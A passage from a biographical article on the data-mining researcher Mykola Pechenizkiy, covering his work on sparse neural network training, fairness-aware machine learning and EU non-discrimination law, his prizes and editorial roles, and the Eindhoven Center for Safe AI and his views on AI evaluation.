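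Suppose a network has 1,000,000 possible connections and 50,000 of them are active at any time, a sparsity of 95%. If each round replaces 15,000 connections, then after 20 rounds at most 50,000 + 20 × 15,000 = 350,000 connections have been active, seven times as many as are active at once. The real number is lower because some of the new connections will have been active before. If they are chosen at random, it averages a little over 300,000.

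Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, proposed that this exploration is what makes the method work. Mocanu and Pechenizkiy were the other two authors. They called the idea in-time over-parameterization, because the network considers a large number of weights over the course of training without ever holding them all together. They measured it by the exploration rate

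$$R_s = \frac{\|\theta_s^1 \cup \theta_s^2 \cup \dots \cup \theta_s^u\|_0}{\|\theta\|_0}.$$

The numerator is the number of connections active in at least one of the $u$ rounds, and the denominator is the number of possible connections. In the example above, $R_s$ is at most 0.35.

A high rate is useful only if each new connection is trained long enough for its weight to reflect its usefulness. Otherwise the weight is still close to zero when the next round begins, and the method removes the connection again. With a fixed training budget, more rounds mean more exploration but less training time for each new connection.

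Liu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training steps between rounds. As the interval shortened, accuracy first rose with the exploration rate, then fell sharply. With intervals of 10 or 30 steps, some networks explored every possible connection but were still much less accurate than networks whose sparse connections never changed.

Training for longer relaxes the trade-off, but it might also improve accuracy by itself. As a control, they trained some networks for the same extended time but stopped replacing connections after the usual 200 or 250 passes through the data. The accuracy of these networks improved but remained well below that of networks that kept exploring. This is good evidence that exploration itself helps, though how much depends on the task. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, exploration rates ranged from 6% to 35%, while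 accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 93.9%.

The main results come from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Liu and colleagues used RigL, a variant of SET that picks new connections by how strongly they would affect the error, and chose its settings to increase exploration.

| Training method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity |
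|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| RigL | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| RigL with more exploration | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| RigL with more exploration, twice the training time | 76.9% | 75.5% |

The dense network reached 76.8%. At 80% sparsity, the sparse network, trained for twice as long, matched it with 84% as many arithmetic operations in training and 42% as many in use. At 90% sparsity, it scored 1.3 percentage points lower than the dense network. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, another network matched its dense counterpart with 2% of the weights.

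RigL, however, must occasionally calculate how all the absent connections would affect the error to choose new ones, so it is not sparse throughout. SET avoids this calculation and, given enough training, even overtook RigL on a small network, but RigL did better on ImageNet. The extra exploration also relied on small batches of training examples, which slow down training on modern networks.

Pechenizkiy and his co-authors later applied sparse training to time series, medical images and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They also used it to identify the most informative input features, which took Pechenizkiy back to the subject of his doctorate. The online bibliography *Mykola Pechenizkiy* lists at least 328 papers by him from 2002 to 2025, with sparse networks among the most frequent subjects from 2021 onwards.

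### Sparse ensembles and untrained networks

An ensemble of neural networks is usually more accurate than a single one, but three networks take three times as much computation to run. *NeuroTrails* (Grooten, Hasanov and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse training to reduce this computation. Its network has a shared trunk of early layers, which runs once per input, and then splits into several heads. Each head is a separate stack of later layers with its own sparse connections, and the network averages the heads' outputs. Training repeatedly replaces weak connections in the trunk and the heads.

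On CIFAR-100, a version with three heads and 80% sparsity reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for an ensemble of three dense networks and 79.8% for a single dense one. It needed 0.47 times as many operations per image as the single network. On ImageNet it reached 78.1%, the same as a dense network with a shared trunk and slightly below the 78.3% of an earlier ensemble of two separate sparse networks. It used 0.67 times the operations of a single network, compared with 2.91 times for the dense trunk-and-heads network and 1.12 times for the earlier sparse ensemble.

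Savings were smaller for language models. With a 350-million-parameter model, Grooten and colleagues left out only 10% of the weights in the layers they made sparse. Their three-headed model reached a perplexity of 20.7, compared with 22.8 for a single model and 21.3 for the full ensemble (lower is better). But it took about twice as much computation to run as the single model.

The heads have to differ enough for averaging to help. When each head had only two of the image network's 12 blocks of layers, the heads disagreed on 2.9% of images and accuracy was 80.9%. With eight blocks per head, they disagreed on 14.6% and accuracy was 83.8%. With no shared trunk, disagreement rose to 16.0% and accuracy fell to 83.6%. Grooten and colleagues conclude that there is a "Goldilocks zone" of disagreement. There is strong evidence that too little disagreement hurts accuracy, but weaker evidence that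 too much does, because the drop was only 0.2 points and repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.1.

A sparse network can make predictions more slowly than a dense one, even though it performs fewer operations. On an ordinary processor, with software designed for sparse networks, the 80% sparse version handled 26 images a second and the single dense network handled 56. At 95% sparsity, the speed rose to 52 images a second, with an accuracy of 83.1%. That is a good result for a small device such as a phone, but Grooten and colleagues name the shortage of hardware that can exploit sparsity as their main limitation.

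In *You Can Have Better Graph Neural Networks by Not Training Weights*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them, such as papers that cite one another. They left the weights at their random starting values and instead trained a score for each connection, gradually removing the connections with the lowest scores. Some of these networks matched fully trained dense ones even with up to 99% of their connections removed.

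The method also helped with very deep graph networks, in which repeated mixing of neighbouring items makes them hard to tell apart. A trained dense network with 32 layers classified only 21.2% of test cases correctly on the Cora dataset. The best of six standard remedies raised this to 75.5%, and the network with untrained weights reached 77.5%. However, searching for the scores is a form of training, and Huang and colleagues were not trying to save computation.

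### Prizes

This work on untrained networks won the best paper award at the Learning on Graphs conference in December 2022. That year Pechenizkiy also shared the best paper award at the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop (ALA) with Ghada Sokar, Elena Mocanu, Decebal Mocanu and Peter Stone. His work with Ben Halstead, Yun Sing Koh, Patricia Riddle and Albert Bifet on data streams won the best research paper award at the data science conference IEEE DSAA in 2022 and the best demo paper award at the data engineering conference IEEE ICDE in 2023.

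The 2009 study of student drop-out received a Test of Time Award at the educational data mining conference in Montreal in July 2019, when Pechenizkiy was president of the field's society. In his award talk, *From Accuracy to Actionability and Accountability* (2019), he joked that the "strong correlations" between winning the prize and holding the presidency did not imply causation.

### Editorial and conference offices

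Pechenizkiy chaired the steering committee of IEEE CBMS, a conference series on computer-based medical systems, from 2012 to 2016. A steering committee oversees a series and typically chooses the next conference's host. In 2016 he joined the editorial board of the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* and became an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Learning Technologies*. Associate editors choose reviewers for submitted articles, weigh their reports and recommend whether to publish the articles. Editorial board members often do the same work or review articles themselves.

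From 2014 to 2016 he was on the guest editorial board for the journal track of ECML PKDD, the main European conference on machine learning and data mining. Researchers submit full journal articles to this track and also present them at the conference. For the 2026 edition, the organisers aimed to get three reviews of each submission and make an initial decision in about ten weeks. Most articles not rejected at that stage would need revision and another review.

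As of August 2026, Pechenizkiy's Eindhoven University of Technology homepage lists him as a senior area chair that year for NeurIPS and ICML, which are among the largest machine learning conferences, and for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. At such conferences, area chairs read the reviews and recommend which papers to accept. A senior area chair supervises several area chairs, checks that they apply similar standards and helps with disputed cases. The programme chairs make the final decisions.

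He also helped run the applied data science track of ECML PKDD in 2025 and co-edited that year's proceedings. He will be general chair in 2027, when the conference will be held in Eindhoven from 20 to 24 September. A general chair oversees the event, including its organisers, budget and venue, and usually leaves the selection of papers to the programme chairs. In June 2024, Zimmermann circulated the steering committee's call for bids to host the 2026 and 2027 conferences, *Call for proposals for the Organization of ECML PKDD 2026, 2027* (2024).

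## Fairness research and the Center for Safe AI, 2010–2026

If a bank or an employer discriminated in the past, a classifier trained on its decisions will learn to do the same. Deleting a sensitive attribute, such as sex or age, seldom solves the problem because other features reveal that attribute. In a public set of German credit records, for example, home ownership is a good predictor of age, so a model that isn't given an applicant's age can still treat age groups differently.

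Pechenizkiy began working on discrimination-aware data mining, now called fairness-aware machine learning, with his Eindhoven colleagues Toon Calders and Faisal Kamiran. In 2009 the three published a way to correct the training data. *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) changed the classifier instead.

### Decision trees with smaller gaps

They measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

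$$disc = P(\hat{y} = + \mid \text{men}) - P(\hat{y} = + \mid \text{women})$$

If a model predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the gap is 0.30.

They first changed how a decision tree is split. The usual method uses the split that best separates the classes. Their method also penalizes a split the more it separates the sensitive groups. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) describes one version that subtracts group separation from class separation and another that divides class separation by group separation.

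A table of ten people from a later chapter by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, can illustrate the subtracting version. Four of the five men and two of the five women have high incomes. The chapter measures how mixed a group is by the Gini score, $1 - (f_+^2 + f_-^2)$, where $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the shares of the two classes. The score is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one. Splitting the ten by sex lowers the average score for income from 0.48 to 0.40, and so does splitting them by whether they went to university, so the two splits tie in an ordinary tree. But the split by sex lowers the score for sex from 0.50 to 0, while the split by education lowers it only to 0.48. Subtracting the drop for sex from the drop for income gives 0.08 − 0.50 = −0.42 for the split by sex and 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 for the split by education,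 so under the new rule the tree splits by education.

The second change, relabelling, flips the predictions of selected leaves after the tree has grown. Each leaf is a profile, such as "non-native, no university degree", and everyone who fits it gets the same prediction. Suppose a negative leaf in the example with 100 men and 100 women holds 4 men and 20 women, and 10 of these 24 people are truly positive. Flipping the leaf raises positive predictions to 64 for men and 50 for women, which cuts the gap from 0.30 to 0.14. The leaf's prediction was correct for 14 people and is now correct for 10, so accuracy across all 200 people falls by 0.02.

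The algorithm flips leaves in order of how much they reduce the gap per unit of accuracy lost, here 0.16/0.02 = 8, and stops once the gap is small enough. This is a shortcut, since finding the best set of leaves is equivalent to the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight, as *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (2019) notes in reusing the method.

The 2013 chapter reports results on the Adult data set, which records whether each of 48,842 people earned over $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. An ordinary decision tree that did not use sex for its predictions still had a gap of 16.65 points, with an accuracy of 86.01%. Training the tree on corrected data reduced the gap to 3.32 points and accuracy to 84.44%. Leaf relabelling could remove the gap while keeping accuracy reasonably high. Predicting a low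 income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree trained on corrected data lost about a sixth of the ordinary tree's advantage over that baseline.

The two main ways to correct the data were massaging and reweighing. Massaging changes the labels of borderline cases. In the ten-person table, it gives one woman a positive label and one man a negative one, so that three of the five people in each group are labelled as high earners. Reweighing keeps the labels but makes some cases count for more. Women with high incomes make up 20% of the table but would make up 30% if sex and income were independent, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Both methods work with many kinds of classifier, but neither guarantees that the trained model will have a small gap. Relabelling is applied to the finished model and can continue until the gap closes, but it works only on decision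 trees.

The new splitting rule did little by itself, which Kamiran and colleagues called a surprising failure. This may be because the rule penalises any split that separates men from women, even when both branches lead to the same prediction. Zhang and Ntoutsi's *FAHT* (2019), a decision tree for data streams, replaced this penalty with a direct measure of how much each split changes the gap.

### Whether equal rates are fair

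Kamiran and colleagues recognised that factors such as a difference in education can explain part of a gap, but their method did not account for this. They also considered only one sensitive attribute with two groups, and warned that removing a gap between the sexes could create one between age groups.

A more basic objection is that fairness may not require equal rates. In the relabelled leaf, 14 of the 24 people with new positive predictions are not truly positive. This is harmless if a positive prediction brings a special offer from a bank, as in the 2013 chapter's running example. If it brings a loan, 14 people who cannot repay will get one. At least ten of them are women, because the leaf contains only four men, so a change intended to help women would leave some of them in debt.

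Pechenizkiy took up this objection with Hilde Weerts and Lambèr Royakkers, also at TU/e. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, argued that the fairness of a prediction depends on what caused the inequality between groups and on what the prediction does to the people concerned. They started from a framework by Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, which locates three sources of inequality:

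- Life's bias prevents people from developing their potential, as when a talented student has no access to a good school.
- Measurement bias distorts the record of what people can do, as when managers give women lower appraisals than equally capable men.
- Technical bias comes from the model, for example when its features are less informative for one group.

They also added unequal utility, meaning that the same prediction can help or harm one group more than another. A job interview, for instance, is usually worth more to someone who is unemployed.

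They then asked when two common fairness metrics are justified. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, so it is the 2010 measure with the gap set to zero. Equalized odds requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a', Y=y)$$

Here $A$ is the group, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. If 20% of one group and 10% of another will fall ill, a perfect test satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

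There is a moral case for demographic parity in job interviews, meaning that equal shares of each group are invited, if all the applicants would benefit from an interview and the groups differ only because unjust circumstances held one of them back. The case is much weaker for a treatment with severe side effects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in a poor district will develop a disease because they lack good food, compared with 100 of 1,000 elsewhere. Treating 150 in each group leaves at least 50 future patients in the poor district untreated and exposes at least 50 healthy people elsewhere to the side effects. Equal treatment rates make this inequality worse, even though it is just as unjust as the one in the hiring example.

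Equalized odds avoids this problem but relies on the recorded outcomes. If doctors have long underdiagnosed the disease in one group, equal error rates on their records do not show that the model is equally accurate for both groups.

### From measuring fairness to enforcing it

Even a justified fairness metric can do harm when an algorithm enforces it. Weerts and colleagues examined a well-known algorithm by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro (2016), which adjusts a model's decisions after training. It can set a different threshold for each group and choose at random between two thresholds.

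As in the drop-out study, a threshold reflects how costly each kind of mistake is. If correct decisions cost nothing and the model's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is

$$t^* = \frac{c(FP)}{c(FP)+c(FN)},$$

where $c(FP)$ is the cost of a wrong acceptance and $c(FN)$ the cost of a wrong rejection. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 for one group treats a wrong rejection in that group as 1.5 times as bad as a wrong acceptance. This may be right if the group has suffered injustice. It may also simply correct the data, as when managers marked everyone in the group down by about the same amount. But the algorithm chooses thresholds to preserve accuracy under the fairness constraint, without knowing which of these reasons applies.

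Adjusting thresholds cannot make a model better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Suppose that, with a false alarm rate of 10%, a test detects 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B. To equalise the detection rates without raising false alarms, the algorithm has to make random mistakes in group A until the detection rate there is also 70%. For every 100 sick people in A, 20 more go undetected, and nobody in B is better off. Philosophers call this kind of objection to equality the levelling-down objection. It is weaker when places are limited, since wrongly rejecting one job applicant gives another a chance.

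Randomisation also means that two identical people can get different decisions. Hardt and colleagues randomise only for people whose scores fall between the two thresholds, but these can be any distance apart, so in the extreme case every decision for a group is random.

Weerts and colleagues concluded that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They retitled the paper *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* in their July 2024 revision. They also questioned whether developers have the moral authority to decide what a fair distribution is, and recommended that developers at least disclose their reasoning.

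The argument is a convincing warning against applying a metric automatically. It is harder to use for choosing a metric, because data alone cannot show whether a gap comes from injustice, faulty records or free choice. The examples are also deliberately simple and cover only the short-term effects of a single decision.

### What EU law requires

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) argued in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the law does not give companies a fairness metric and a permitted gap to follow. Raphaële Xenidis is a legal scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, and Pechenizkiy was one of the five authors.

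EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows very few exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, such as a minimum height of 1.70 m for police recruits, puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Whether an algorithm is lawful can therefore depend on which category it falls into, and Weerts and colleagues found the category hard to predict in three well-known cases.

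The Dutch tax administration used citizenship as a risk factor when it checked claims for childcare benefits. The Dutch Data Protection Authority analysed this as indirect discrimination, although it looks like direct discrimination. Nationality had some relevance to whether a person qualified, and a factor that also took residence status into account would have discriminated less. Parents also had great difficulty obtaining evidence, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

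Amazon developed a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning, for example, a women's chess team. The company said it never used the tool. If Amazon had used it in the EU, a court could have treated the penalty as direct discrimination on the grounds that such phrases are inseparable from sex. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted this argument for pregnancy, but it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. If a court had instead treated the penalty as indirect discrimination, Amazon could have cited the tool's accuracy in its defence. That defence would have been weak if the accuracy test had relied on the same biased decisions as the training, as can happen in insurance fraud detection.

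The third case is face analysis software that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other groups. The Court has so far failed to recognise discrimination on a combination of grounds. A claim may fail if neither race nor sex is enough on its own, even when the combined disadvantage is large.

The Court has also not set a numerical limit. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation after dismissal, and the Court did not consider the women's share considerably smaller. In the police case, it found that the height rule disadvantaged "far more women than men". A developer cannot infer from these rulings that a gap of 8.5 points is always safe, or that the 3.32-point gap in the income experiment would be.

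Some technical remedies could themselves be unlawful. When a law granted a paid holiday only to members of certain religions, the Court ruled that an employer had to extend the benefit to other workers and could not restore equality by withdrawing it. Levelling down conflicts with that ruling. Separate thresholds for men and women resemble quotas, which the Court has accepted only when they are flexible.

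Weerts and colleagues therefore advised developers to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, and who should bear the cost of inequality, before asking what value a metric should have. Much of their analysis applies rulings about human decisions to algorithms by analogy, so the Court could still decide cases about algorithms differently. But their main point does not depend on any one ruling, because the Court weighs the circumstances of each case.

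### The Center for Safe AI

By November 2024, TU/e was recruiting several assistant professors as founding faculty of a Center for Safe AI, according to a copy of the vacancy on IamExpat's *Assistant Professors in Safe AI*. The center probably dates from about then. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Assistant Professors in Safe AI* names Pechenizkiy as director and lists five research themes:

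- Value alignment concerns whether AI agrees with moral values and ethical standards.
- Compliance covers audits and certification under laws and policies.
- Robustness means that systems continue to work in unexpected situations and under attack.
- Frugality means using less data, computation and other resources.
- Human collaboration covers ways for people and AI to work together.

In AI safety, "alignment" often means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The center uses the term more broadly, to cover values that include fairness, accountability, justice and transparency. Pechenizkiy's fairness research therefore falls under the center's first theme.

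The university intended to judge the center and its researchers on whether they reach their targets and "much less on traditional research metrics". Each new assistant professor would receive funding for a doctoral candidate or postdoctoral researcher, teach one course and supervise students. The vacancy lists ambitions such as guiding the national implementation of the EU's AI Act and tripling the speed of research and development. It does not explain how that speed would be measured or set a deadline for tripling it, and without such details outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the center has succeeded. The vacancy names no researchers other than Pechenizkiy and, as expected at the founding stage, reports no results.

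### Public views on AI

In 2019 Pechenizkiy gave a talk at a conference in Egypt on how fairness, accountability and transparency interact in predictive analytics. At the time he led the Responsible Data Science programme at Eindhoven University of Technology's Data Science Center. The same year he was one of four speakers at Artificial Moral Agents, a symposium on the ethics of AI. The university news site, Cursor, covered the symposium in *‘In the past, computer scientists did not focus on ethics and fairness’*.

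Pechenizkiy discussed his efforts to make AI fair and responsible in Eindhoven University of Technology's interview *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* (16 March 2021). According to the interview's introduction, algorithms can seriously disadvantage vulnerable people even when nobody intends to discriminate. His research with Kamiran and Calders also started from this observation.

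Pechenizkiy's most detailed recent statement is the abstract of his keynote for the 2026 FedCSIS computer science conference, *Advancing the Science of Safe and Trustworthy AI Evaluation*. In it, he argues that good benchmark scores do not establish that a system will behave reliably in use. One reason is that developers who optimise for a benchmark can raise the score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure, an instance of Goodhart's law.

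The other reasons concern validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Appraisal scores, for instance, are a doubtful measure of how good an employee is. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. Suppose a model gets every common case right and half of the rare ones. It scores 95% on a benchmark where 10% of the cases are rare, but only 75% in use if half the cases it meets are rare.

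Pechenizkiy would keep benchmarks but add other kinds of evaluation, including stress tests, tests on data unlike the training data, deliberate attacks and tests in which people interact with the system. He also recommends checking how uncertain a system's answers are, monitoring it throughout its use and studying its effects on people and organisations. Monitoring fits naturally with his work on concept drift. He does not rank these methods in the abstract, and Goodhart's law applies to them too, because developers can train a system to pass a known stress test just as they can for a known benchmark. Evaluators would therefore have to keep changing the tests.

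The keynote abstract and the center's vacancy notice take no position on catastrophic risk or on pausing AI development. The 2023 paper on EU law predicted rules on algorithmic bias within a few years and discussed which gaps in existing law those rules should address.

### Present posts

In August 2026 Pechenizkiy's homepage listed him as director of the Center for Safe AI, full professor and chair of Data Mining at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), and adjunct professor at Jyväskylä. In July 2026 the TU/e research portal also linked him to the scientific boards of the university's AI institute, EAISI, and the Dutch research school SIKS, and to the AI institute at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. Parts of the portal profile are out of date, so the affiliations listed there are less certain.

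His homepage also lists him as "GC", presumably general chair, of the 2025 European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (EWAF). It lists service to the SafeAI workshop at UAI 2025, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, without giving his role.
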